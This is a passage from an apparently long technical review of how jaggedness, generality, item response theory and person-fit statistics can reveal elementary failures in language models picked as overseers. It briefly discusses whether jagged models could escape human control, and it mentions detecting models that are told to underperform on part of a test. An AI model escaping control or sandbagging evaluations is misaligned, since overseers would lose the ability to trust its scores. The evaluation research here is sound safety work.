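Morris and colleagues suggest tracking J from one generation of models to the next, but tests rarely stay useful long enough to do this. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a test no longer separates the leading models once they approach full marks, so the set of informative tests keeps changing. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, came out in March 2026, leading models reportedly scored 0.51%, against 100% for people. Later that year, according to *Tycho* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games with a score of 100. A profile that included those games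 would have had a deep valley in the spring and none by the end of the year.

Krakauer measures unevenness across a population of models by calculating how much of the variation in their scores on four benchmarks a single factor can explain. The share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for four released from September 2024 onwards. The drop is consistent with a shift towards more specialised models, but four models are too few to establish this. Scores bunched near the top of a test could also lower the share.

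Finally, J leaves out how good a model is overall. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines level and balance in one number. It averages a model's skill scores in progressively stricter ways, ranging from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, and then averages the results. For two skills scored at 90 and 10, the ordinary mean is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean, which the weaker score dominates, is 18. On ten published scores for GPT-5, the measure gives 24% where the ordinary mean gives 58%, largely because GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories. Such a strict measure suits a job in which one weak skill can do great damage, but only if the list is limited to skills the job requires. For an overseer that reads written reports, the list would leave out hearing.

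### Is a jagged model more dangerous or less?

Morris and colleagues describe two opposing ways jaggedness could affect safety. A model with superhuman coding or scientific skill but little awareness of context may lack the common sense to act safely, and could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. But a very jagged model may also be unable to carry out a complex plan without people to fill the gaps in its skills, which arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than an evenly skilled model of similar strength. They leave the question of how jaggedness relates to actual harm to future research.

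The two readings can both be right because one concerns accidents and the other loss of control. Which one applies depends on what the model is weak at, and J does not show that. A model that matches the average person at four skills and is 3 standard deviations above average at a fifth has a J of 1.2. So does a model that is 3 standard deviations below average at the fifth. The first might be useful as a specialist overseer, but the second has a serious blind spot.

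The reassuring reading also assumes that only a person can fill the gaps. Companies now run models in teams and give them tools, so a model that cannot plan may work alongside one that can. Morris and colleagues calculate J for a model without tools, but acknowledge that the jaggedness of the deployed system may matter more in practice. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. They add that tests of cognitive ability are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

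### Generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines generality in terms of task difficulty instead of a list of skills. A system is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. A system that solves very hard tasks but fails trivial ones has low generality, however high its average score.

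To measure this, they plot the share of items a system solves, ψ(h), at each difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh.

They then calculate M = ∫h·ψ(h) dh, which gives more weight to successes on harder items. From these they get the spread, and generality is its reciprocal:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), generality = 1/S.

A spread (S) of zero means success drops from 100% to 0% at a single point. If success falls gradually along a normal curve, S equals the curve's standard deviation. The formula also works for ragged curves that have no meaningful slope.

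Suppose three models take a test with items spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, and each gets half of them right.

| Items the model solves | Average score | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All those below difficulty 5 | 50% | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of those at every difficulty | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| All those above difficulty 5 | 50% | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

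If this were one of the tests in a jaggedness profile, all three models would get the same z-score, and J would not distinguish them. Only the first model's success on a hard item would justify the usual inference that it would also succeed on an easier one, and the third model would be dangerous to trust with oversight.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues considered using the variance of a system's scores across tasks, a measure close to J, and gave three objections. Scores on different tasks may not be comparable, the tasks may differ in difficulty, and the result depends on how one groups items into tasks. Comparing each score with a human average partly answers the first two objections, but the third still applies to J.

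One study applied its measure of generality to 48 people and 12 computer programs that completed series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed simple ones that followed another pattern. People can also do worse on easier tasks, as 13% of 496 participants did in a test of 23 mazes.

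A model's generality can't be used to tell which easy items it will fail, and it depends on how one measures difficulty. For mazes, the size and the number of steps are reasonable measures. Even a simpler task, such as classifying iris flowers from four measurements, has several plausible measures of difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 computer classifiers on that task, the more capable ones tended to be less general under one measure (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general under another (0.11). It is even harder to predict how difficult an error in a research report will be to find. Testers can instead estimate difficulty from the results of many test-takers, as item response theory does, but a model's generality then depends partly on who those test-takers were.

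## How does item response theory place models and tasks on one scale?

Item response theory (IRT) places each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty on the same scale, and uses the gap between them to calculate the probability of a right answer. This lets testers compare models that took different items, and measure a model with far fewer items. But in its simplest form, IRT assigns the same ability to all models with the same number of right answers on a test, whether they failed the hard items or the easy ones. Testers who use IRT to save items also stop giving easy ones to strong models, so they are unlikely to find elementary failures in an overseer.

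### What does a right answer reveal?

If nearly every model can solve an item, a right answer barely distinguishes one model from the rest. A right answer to an item that defeats most models is better evidence of high ability. To weigh answers in this way, a tester needs to know how likely models of different ability are to solve each item. The simplest formula for this is the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, named after the mathematician Georg Rasch:

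P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

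Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point is a convention. Testers usually set it at the average ability of some population, according to *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020), a primer from the testing organisation ETS. A model with an ability of 0 is therefore average among the models in the tester's data, and it makes no sense to call a model with an ability of 2 "twice as able" as one with an ability of 1.

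Under this formula, the odds of a right answer, P/(1 − P), equal e^(θ − b). If one model's ability is one unit higher than another's, its odds are e, or about 2.7, times as high on every item, because b cancels out. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that this constant ratio lets testers compare models that answered different items. The ratio is constant only if the formula fits, and it doesn't fit when one model does better than another on hard items but worse on easy ones, or better at mathematics but worse at coding.

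The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination (a) sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of succeeding if a is 2, but 62% if a is 0.5.

The three-parameter model allows for guessing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which fits all three versions to language models, writes it as in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026):

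P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

Here c is the chance that a test-taker of very low ability gets the item right. On a question with four options it might be 0.25, and a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty would then succeed 62.5% of the time. An overseer that only approves or rejects could get half of its verdicts right by guessing, so c could be about 0.5. A test of such verdicts needs many more items than a test in which the overseer has to locate the error.

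### Three right answers out of six

Suppose a model answers six items, all with a discrimination of 1, and gets three right. The table shows the chance of success on each item for a model with an ability of 0.

| Difficulty b | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer at θ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The usual way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. IRT assumes local independence: once ability is fixed, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another. The probability of the whole set of answers is therefore the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the number of right answers. The logarithm of the product is

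ln L = rθ − Σxᵢbᵢ − Σ ln(1 + e^(θ − bᵢ)).

Only the middle term, Σxᵢbᵢ, depends on which items the model got right. It does not contain θ, so it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. The peak is where the slope is zero:

r = ΣPᵢ.

The estimate is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. The six probabilities in the table add up to 3, so a model with three right answers has an estimated ability of 0. All 20 ways of getting three of the six items right give this estimate, so a model that solves only the three easiest items gets the same estimate as one that solves only the three hardest.

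The Rasch estimate therefore discards the pattern of answers. Reporting only the share of right answers does the same, and Stanford AIMS Lab notes that this is harmless only if the pattern carries no further information about ability. Person-fit statistics such as l_z use the discarded term, Σxᵢbᵢ.

The other two formulas take some account of the pattern, but a tester can't rely on them to penalise failures on easy items. The next table gives estimates for the same two sets of answers under different assumptions about the items.

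| Formula | Three easiest right | Three hardest right |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0 | 0 |
| Two-parameter, with a = 2 for the three hardest items | −0.01 | 1.59 |
| Three-parameter, with a = 1 and c = 0.25 for every item | −0.29 | Lower than any finite value |

The two-parameter formula weights each right answer by the item's discrimination and ignores its difficulty. If the hard items happen to discriminate better, a model that solves them but fails every easy item comes out well ahead. Under the three-parameter formula, which allows for guessing, the model probably solved the hard items by luck, so the same answers put it at the bottom of the scale. That may be sensible for a student taking a multiple-choice test, but it would be wrong for a model that really can do the hard items and not the easy ones. Livingston warns that in human testing such a pattern is improbable at every level of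 ability, so the most likely value may be far from the truth.

### Choosing the most informative items

Fisher information measures how much an item is expected to reveal about a test-taker's ability. For the one- and two-parameter models it is

I = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information is highest when the test-taker has an even chance of success, and close to zero when success or failure is nearly certain. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√ΣI, where I is the information from each item. In the six-item example, the total is 0.91 and the standard error is 1.05. The model's ability could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2 to 2, so six answers are too few to estimate even this one quantity precisely.

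Adaptive testing uses this formula to estimate a test-taker's ability precisely with fewer items. The computer starts with a rough estimate, picks the unused item that gives the most information at that level, updates the estimate after the answer and repeats. Right answers lead to harder items and wrong answers to easier ones. Testing companies have used this method for years in exams such as the GRE, which is used in US graduate admissions.

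Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied item response theory to language models. They fitted the two-parameter model separately to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during their training. The table compares their method with random selection of items. "Rank distance" is how far a model's predicted rank on a second benchmark of the same skill was from its actual rank. "Variation" is how much scores fluctuated from one point in training to the next. Lower is better for both.

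| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, scored by IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, scored by IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance came from scoring by ability instead of accuracy. Adaptive selection added a small improvement on short tests and almost none on long ones, but it roughly halved the variation even with 500 items. The method clearly works for ranking the models in this experiment, which were small by current standards.

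Choosing items adaptively can make a test much shorter. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 4,985 items, about 31 adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate ability with 95% reliability. However, models then answer different questions, which makes direct comparison harder, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes. The share of right answers also no longer measures performance on the full benchmark, because the algorithm selects items for each model, aiming for ones it has an even chance of solving. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) therefore uses the fitted formula to reconstruct the full benchmark score.

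### Why adaptive tests miss easy failures

The larger drawback for someone choosing an overseer is that a strong model soon stops getting easy questions. By the Rasch formula, a model with an ability of 3 has a 99.6% chance of answering the easiest of the six items above correctly and a 62% chance on the hardest, so the hardest carries about 58 times as much information. When Hofmann and colleagues tested the language model OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, the selected items were very easy early in its training and became harder as it improved.

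Adaptive testing deliberately skips the items on which a model would almost certainly score high or low (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, 2026). Some methods add a little randomness. The method in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), for example, picks at random from the five most informative items, but on a large benchmark all five will usually be close to the model's level.

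Fisher information is an expected value, averaged over a right and a wrong answer using the probabilities from the formula itself. By the formula, a model with an ability of 3 fails the easiest item only 0.4% of the time, so that failure hardly counts in the average, even though it would be the most important result of the test if it happened. Adaptive selection relies on such failures being as rare as the formula predicts, which may not be true of a jagged model.

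Testers may also throw out items that would reveal a weakness. Balkır and colleagues remove any item on which weaker models tend to do better than stronger ones. This is reasonable because such items often have wrong answer keys. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. In one case the scoring accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" as wrong. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled items in a random test of 100 items, compared with 0.01 in their adaptive test. The adaptive test had fewer because mislabelled items tend to discriminate poorly and so carry little information.

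But strong models can also fail an item because they share a blind spot, even though its answer key is right. The statistics look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the item to tell which it is. A tester who removes such items automatically may delete the best evidence against a candidate overseer.

An adaptive test therefore estimates a model's general level well, but a tester who wants to find elementary failures has to add many easy items that the adaptive procedure would leave out. If a model fails one easy item in a hundred, independently each time, the tester needs about 300 easy items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 31 easy items the chance is only 27%, and few of the 31 items in an adaptive test of a strong model would be easy.

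### Fitting the scale with few models

Before testers can use any of these formulas, they have to estimate each item's difficulty from the answers of many test-takers. This step, called calibration, is much harder for AI than for people. According to Livingston, most experts would want at least 150 responses per item for the one-parameter model and 250 for the two-parameter model, and many would want more. Large exams easily get that many responses.

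Benchmarks have far more items and far fewer test-takers than human tests do. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines a safety benchmark using 81 models and 398 items, and NIST, the US standards agency, fitted related statistical models to 22 leading language models in early 2026. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used only 12 language models to calibrate 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. With the Rasch formula and complete data, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models solved it. With 12 models, that count can take 13 values, from 0 to 12, so more than 3,000 items would share each difficulty on average.

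The estimates are least stable at the ends of the scale. Balkır and colleagues use a simple formula for difficulty,

b = ln((1 − p)/p),

where p is the average score on the item. If 11 of 12 models solve an item, its difficulty is −2.4. If one more model slips, the difficulty rises to −1.6. If all 12 solve it, there is no finite value, and the tester needs some further assumption to assign one. Hofmann and colleagues describe the same problem at the top: items that no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the scale cannot rank them for a stronger model that comes along later. At the bottom, this affects the elementary items that matter for finding an overseer's blind spots. A tester may know that an item is easy for models but have little idea how easy.

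Language models also resemble one another more than students do, because many come from a few companies and several may be versions of the same system. Balkır and colleagues ran 21 models from six families at four randomness settings each to get 84 "test-takers". Four runs of one model will share many mistakes, so these 84 provide much less information than 84 unrelated people would. If a whole family shares a weakness, items that test it will look hard for models in general. Abilities also tend to cluster, for example around successive generations of models, whereas standard calibration methods often assume a bell curve.

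A person usually answers each question once, but a model can answer the same question many times. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, testers can therefore estimate a model's probability of success on each question directly and check whether it follows the formula. Repeated answers make each model's results more precise, but they don't make up for having too few different models.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these problems matter. They took realistic item properties and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks, and used them to simulate tables of right and wrong answers under three common IRT models. Because they knew the true values behind the simulated answers, they could check how well different estimation tools recovered them. They compared four:

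- Marginal maximum likelihood finds the item properties that best explain the answers, averaged over an assumed distribution of abilities.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of random values for the abilities and item properties, favouring those that explain the answers well.
- Variational inference replaces that calculation with a simpler approximation that runs faster.
- A neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, the kind of tool that Zhou, Huang and colleagues used, trains two linked neural networks, one for the models and one for the items.

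No approach worked well in all 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical tools could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve, both of which are common in AI testing. The simulated answers were also generated from an IRT formula. Real models may have several separate abilities, so errors on real benchmarks could well be larger.

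*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more encouraging about small samples. It calibrates item difficulties on only 12 models, then repeats the calibration 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. This shows that no single model determined the results, but any two of the repeated calibrations still shared at least ten models. If all 12 models have the same weakness, it will affect every calibration. A high correlation across a whole benchmark can also hide large errors among the few easiest items. A stricter check would calibrate the items on models from some companies and test whether the difficulties hold for models from others.

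## How does a person-fit statistic reveal what a score hides?

A person-fit statistic uses the pattern of right and wrong answers, which is lost in both a score and a Rasch ability estimate. It can distinguish a model that solves the three easiest of the six example items from one that solves the three hardest. These statistics work well when a weakness affects many items but are much less dependable for a single elementary failure. An extreme value also does not identify its cause.

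### Guttman errors

The simplest method starts from an ideal pattern that the sociologist Louis Guttman described in the 1940s. A test-taker who follows it gets every item right up to some difficulty and every harder item wrong, which is also what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mean by full generality. If items are ordered from easiest to hardest, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal pattern for three right answers out of six is 111000.

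A Guttman error is a pair of items in which the test-taker fails the easier one and solves the harder one. Pattern 111000 has none, while pattern 000111 has nine because each of the three failures pairs with each of the three successes. Pattern 011100 has three because the test-taker fails the easiest item but solves three harder ones.

Counting these errors requires only ranking the items by difficulty, so a tester can do it without fitting an IRT model. But each error counts the same, no matter how much easier the failed item was than the solved one. The highest possible count also depends on the score. It is nine for three right answers out of six, but only five for five out of six. Testers can divide by this maximum, but then a model that misses only the easiest item gets the worst possible value.

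Some Guttman errors are normal. Under the Rasch formula, a test-taker who gets three of the six example items right makes 0.9 errors on average. A better statistic would compare a pattern with the formula's predictions rather than Guttman's ideal.

### How l_z works

Drasgow, Levine and Williams (1984), in *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*, introduced such a statistic, which they published in a journal the following year and which testers now call l_z. It starts from the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern:

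ln L = Σ[xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)].

Here xᵢ is the answer to an item, scored 1 or 0, and Pᵢ is the chance of a right answer at the estimated ability. Each answer adds a negative number, which is close to zero if the answer was expected and large if it was surprising. For a model with an ability of 0, solving the easiest of the six items adds ln 0.924, or −0.08, while failing it adds ln 0.076, or −2.58.

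The total is hard to interpret on its own because its usual value depends on the examinee's ability. Drasgow and colleagues showed this with the 85-item verbal section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. The average total was about −36 for the weakest examinees, −42 for those with an ability near −1 and −30 for the strongest. A total of −42 was ordinary for examinees with an ability near −1 but quite low for the strongest.

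To put everyone on a common scale, l_z subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation:

l_z = (ln L − E) / SD,

E = Σ[Pᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − Pᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)],

SD² = ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)[ln(Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ))]².

For the six items at an ability of 0, E is −2.81 and SD is 1.29. The table shows the formula's results for four patterns, each with three right answers.

| Pattern, easiest item first | Guttman errors | ln L | l_z |
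|---|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 0 | −1.51 | 1.0 |
| 011100 | 3 | −4.51 | −1.3 |
| 101010 | 3 | −4.51 | −1.3 |
| 000111 | 9 | −10.51 | −6.0 |

These differences come entirely from Σxᵢbᵢ, the term that has no effect on the Rasch ability estimate. In this example, each Guttman error lowers l_z by about 0.78 because adjacent items are exactly one unit of difficulty apart. On a real test with uneven gaps, l_z and the number of Guttman errors can rank response patterns differently.

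### Why one easy failure can pass

Testers often treat an l_z below −1.64 as a warning, because 5% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value. Pattern 000111 is far below the cutoff, but 011100 passes even though it includes a failure on the easiest item. This is reasonable, because about one in eight test-takers who fit the Rasch formula and get three of these items right will make at least three Guttman errors, as 011100 does. Six answers are too few to tell a gap in ability from an ordinary slip, so a short test can easily miss an isolated failure.

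A longer test makes a failure easier to detect if the failure recurs. If the test has ten items at each of the six difficulties, and the model repeats pattern 011100 ten times, it fails all ten of the easiest items and its l_z is −4.2. But if it fails only one of the easiest items, that failure changes l_z less than it would on a shorter test. Moving one success from an easiest item to an item of difficulty 0.5 lowers l_z by 2.3 on the six-item test, but by only 0.7 on the 60-item test.

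A failure on an easy item stands out more when the model is strong, as a candidate overseer usually is. A model that solves every item except the easiest has an estimated ability of 2.4 and an l_z of −3.5, well below the cutoff.

Even so, the Rasch formula predicts some elementary failures. For a model with an ability of 3, it predicts about 1.2 failures in 300 items as easy as the easiest one here. A model that fails 1% of such items would have about three failures, but a model that fits the formula would also have three or more about one time in eight. A person-fit statistic could hardly tell these two models apart, although the difference could matter a lot in an overseer. A tester who needs to find elementary failures should therefore look at each one, whatever the value of l_z.

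### Outfit and infit

Users of the Rasch model often prefer two other statistics, outfit and infit. Both start from the squared difference between each answer and its predicted probability:

outfit = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − Pᵢ)² / [Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)],

infit = Σ(xᵢ − Pᵢ)² / ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ),

where n is the number of items. Both are close to 1 on average when the answers fit the formula. Higher values mean more surprises, and lower values mean an unusually tidy pattern.

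| Pattern | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 011100 | 2.49 | 1.60 |
| 101010 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| 000111 | 6.10 | 4.20 |

The second and third patterns have the same l_z, but outfit is clearly higher for 011100 and infit is slightly higher for 101010. This is because outfit divides each squared difference by P(1 − P), which is small for items that are very easy or very hard for the test-taker. Failing the easiest item adds 12.2 to the outfit sum, while failing the third-easiest adds 1.6. In infit, no single answer can add more than 1 to the numerator.

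Sinharay (2026) points out in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that these statistics and l_z belong to one class. They all add up the differences between answers and predictions but weight them differently. As the gap between ability and difficulty widens, infit's weight levels off, l_z's grows in proportion to the gap, and outfit's grows exponentially.

Outfit is therefore the most useful of the three for spotting a single failure on an easy item in a long test. If a model with an ability of 3 fails an item with a difficulty of −2.5, that one answer adds about 2.4 to its outfit, even on a 100-item test. This sensitivity also makes outfit easy to distort, because one wrong answer key on an easy item would have the same effect.

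### Where on the scale do the surprises lie?

All of these statistics compress a response pattern into one number. A person response function keeps more detail by giving a test-taker's chance of success at each level of difficulty. An IRT item curve instead gives the chance of success on one item at each level of ability.

*The person response function as a tool in person-fit research* (Sijtsma and Meijer, 2001) explains how to estimate this function. The tester orders the items by the share of test-takers who failed them, divides them into equal groups, such as eight groups of ten for an 80-item test, and works out one test-taker's share of right answers in each group. The shares should fall or stay level from the easiest group to the hardest. Low success on the easy groups suggests carelessness, and high success on the hard ones suggests guessing. A steep drop means the test-taker's success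 depends closely on difficulty.

Suppose a model gets 8, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 7 and 5 items right in the eight groups, for a total of 68 out of 80, or 85%. Its elementary failures in the first group deserve a closer look, but they could be luck. If the first two groups were equally hard, two failures among their 20 items would both fall in the first group 24% of the time. Four failures in the first group and none in the second would be more convincing, since that would happen by chance only 4% of the time. Sijtsma and Meijer acknowledge that their test for such dips is conservative, so only fairly large ones count as significant.

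A dip is evidence of misfit only if the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. They do under the Rasch formula, but not necessarily when some items discriminate better than others. For example, one item might have a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 0.5, and another a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. By the two-parameter formula, a model with an ability of 2 has an 82% chance of solving the supposedly easier item and a 98% chance of solving the harder one. It would show a dip while fitting the formula perfectly. Sijtsma and Meijer mention that a dip may also occur because the items measure different abilities.

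### Correcting for an estimated ability

The cutoff of −1.64 assumes that l_z follows a standard normal distribution when a test-taker's responses fit the model. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024) write in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* that this holds only if the tester knows the test-taker's true ability and the test has infinitely many items. Drasgow and colleagues had already called their standardisation "at best, approximate", because it relied on an estimated ability.

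Estimating ability makes every answer pattern look slightly less surprising than it should, because the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability that best fits those same answers. The values of l_z therefore vary less than a standard normal variable would, and too few test-takers fall below the cutoff, however long the test is.

Snijders (2001), in *Asymptotic null distribution of person fit statistics with estimated person parameter*, worked out how to correct for this. Sinharay's newer derivation gives a simpler formula. The corrected variance is

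SD² − Var(θ̂) × [ΣPᵢ′wᵢ]²,

where Var(θ̂) is the variance of the ability estimate, Pᵢ′ is the slope of the item's curve at that ability, and wᵢ is ln(Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)). Because the formula subtracts a square, the corrected variance can't be larger than the original. For long tests, the resulting statistic, which researchers call l_z*, does approach a standard normal distribution.

In the worked example at an ability of 0, the correction is zero because the easy and hard items balance exactly. It matters more for strong test-takers. Most items are easy for them, so most of the weights are positive and add up instead of cancelling. Sinharay illustrates this with 50 items spread evenly over difficulties from −2 to 2. A test-taker with an ability of 0 has a better than even chance on 25 of them, compared with 49 for one with an ability of 2. For the model that missed only the easiest of six items,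 the correction reduces the standard deviation from 1.21 to 0.91 and moves the statistic from −3.5 to −4.6.

Short tests cause a different error, which can run in the opposite direction. Gorney and colleagues show that with few items the distribution of l_z has a long tail of low values, so extreme results occur more often than the normal curve predicts. In the same six-item example, among test-takers who fit the Rasch formula and get five items right, about one in 230 misses only the easiest. The normal curve gives odds of about one in 4,000 for the uncorrected value of −3.5 and about one in 500,000 for the corrected value of −4.6, so the correction for ability makes the result look even more extreme than it is. On such a short test, a tester would do better to calculate the exact probability by listing every possible pattern with the same score.

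Sinharay checked the corrected statistic on simulated tests of 12, 36 and 72 items. Each length had 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examinees, with no misfit. At a cutoff meant to flag 1% of examinees, the standard version with the usual ability estimate flagged 1.7% on the shortest test and 1.3% on the longest. With some other ability estimates, part of the excess comes from an unnecessary shift in the average. One formula in Snijders's paper included this shift, and textbooks and software copied it. With one such estimate, removing the shift reduced false flags on the 12-item test from 1.6% to 1.2%.

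These differences are small compared with the effect of choosing the wrong formula for the items. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* reports that the wrong formula can greatly increase the rate of false flags at particular levels of ability. An acceptable overall rate might therefore hide a high rate among the strongest models, which are the most likely candidates for oversight roles.

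### Which statistic detects what?

No statistic is best for every kind of misfit. *Methodology Review* (2001), a survey by Meijer and Sijtsma, concluded that detection depends on the kind of misfit, the length of the test and the test-taker's ability. It found sound methods for the Rasch model, but for other IRT models most of the statistics did not follow their theoretical distributions on short or moderate-length tests.

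To measure the effect of ability, Drasgow and colleagues took real SAT answers from 300 examinees in each of five ability bands and altered 10%, 20% or 30% of each person's answers. They replaced answers with random choices or blanks to imitate a score that was too low, and marked answers as correct regardless of what the examinee had chosen to imitate one that was too high.

In both cases, heavier tampering was easier to detect. Strong examinees rarely get many easy items wrong, so scores that were too low were easiest to catch among them. Scores that were too high were easiest to catch among weak examinees, because giving a strong examinee more right answers changes little. This is encouraging for testing an overseer, because unexpected failures by a strong model are the easier kind of misfit to find, provided there are enough of them.

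But l_z still leaves some of the evidence unused. In *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores*, Drasgow and Levine (1986) compared statistics of this kind with the best possible test for each kind of misfit. Standardised statistics like l_z were far from optimal for the sort of low scores they expected from reading problems or poor test-taking strategies. Recording only whether each answer was right or wrong also made some unusual patterns much harder to detect. A tester can avoid this loss by recording which wrong answer was given, since a bizarre mistake on an easy item is more informative than a common one. But when Drasgow and colleagues took account of which wrong option each examinee chose, they caught more of the low scores and fewer of the high ones.

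Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics in 2003. One of them, H^T, measures how closely a test-taker's pattern of answers agrees with everyone else's, without using an IRT formula. Random answers give a value near zero, and answers that fit the Rasch model give a somewhat positive one. Linacre, in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, reports that Karabatsos found 0.22 the best cutoff for identifying unusual examinees. Linacre doubts that one cutoff suits every data set, and suggests finding the right value for each with a small simulation. In Linacre's informal analyses, H^T correlated at about −0.9 with infit, so the two often pick out the same people.

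*Adjusted Rasch person fit statistics* compared H^T with four statistics that, unlike H^T, use the Rasch formula. H^T was substantially better on simulated tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of 10. Such rankings depend on the kinds of misfit the researchers simulated, which may not resemble the way a language model fails.

Sinharay recommends l_z and its relatives when the misfit could take any form, but notes that a more specific test can be more powerful when the tester expects a particular form. One such test checks whether a person has the same ability on two sets of items. Before seeing the results, a tester looking for elementary failures in an overseer could put the easiest items in one set and the rest in the other.

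### What a flag means

People produce improbable answer patterns for many reasons, and Drasgow and colleagues list several that make a score too high or too low. An examinee may have memorised some answers beforehand or copied them from a stronger neighbour. Another may skip a line on the answer sheet and put a run of correct answers in the wrong spaces. Some examinees take the test in an unfamiliar language, and others interpret an easy question creatively and reach a well-reasoned answer that doesn't match the key. Lucky guesses on hard items can also produce improbable patterns, as can a missing skill, as when a pupil who is good at algebra has never learned fractions.

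Sometimes the cause of a poor fit has little to do with the questions. In a sample of 464 SAT examinees, Drasgow and colleagues used a version of their statistic that treats a blank as a possible answer. Twenty people had values below −2.4, where a normal distribution predicts about four. Eleven of the 20 had left at least 30 of the 85 items blank, compared with 16 of the other 444. A model that refuses some easy items, or reaches its output limit before answering them, could also look like a misfit if the tester marks the missing answers as wrong.

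The same l_z value can even require opposite corrections to the ability estimate. Pattern 000111 has an l_z of −6.0 and an ability estimate of 0, whether the examinee copied the last three answers or put the first three in the wrong spaces. If the examinee copied, the estimate is too high, because the three hard successes are not evidence of ability and the remaining evidence is three failures on easy items. If the first three answers were misplaced, those failures should be ignored, and the estimate is too low for someone who solved every hard item.

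Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the response pattern. Sinharay advises against relying on a person-fit statistic alone to prove cheating, and suggests combining it with seating charts, video recordings or follow-up interviews. *Person Fit Statistics* quotes four ways to respond to a flag from Meijer and Sijtsma's survey. A tester can estimate ability separately on groups of items that fit the formula, or correct the pattern, for instance by removing items the examinee never reached, and estimate again. The tester can also withhold the result and test the person again, or decide that the misfit is too small to matter.

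## What have person-fit tests found in language models?

Person-fit tests can detect when a model behaves differently on one part of a test than on the rest, at least when researchers have told the model to do so. They have also identified improbable answer patterns on medical exam questions, mostly among weak models. These results help a tester decide whether to believe a model's score, but a search for papers up to early December 2026 found none that tests whether models with improbable patterns also make poor overseers.

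### Eight safety benchmarks, 192 models

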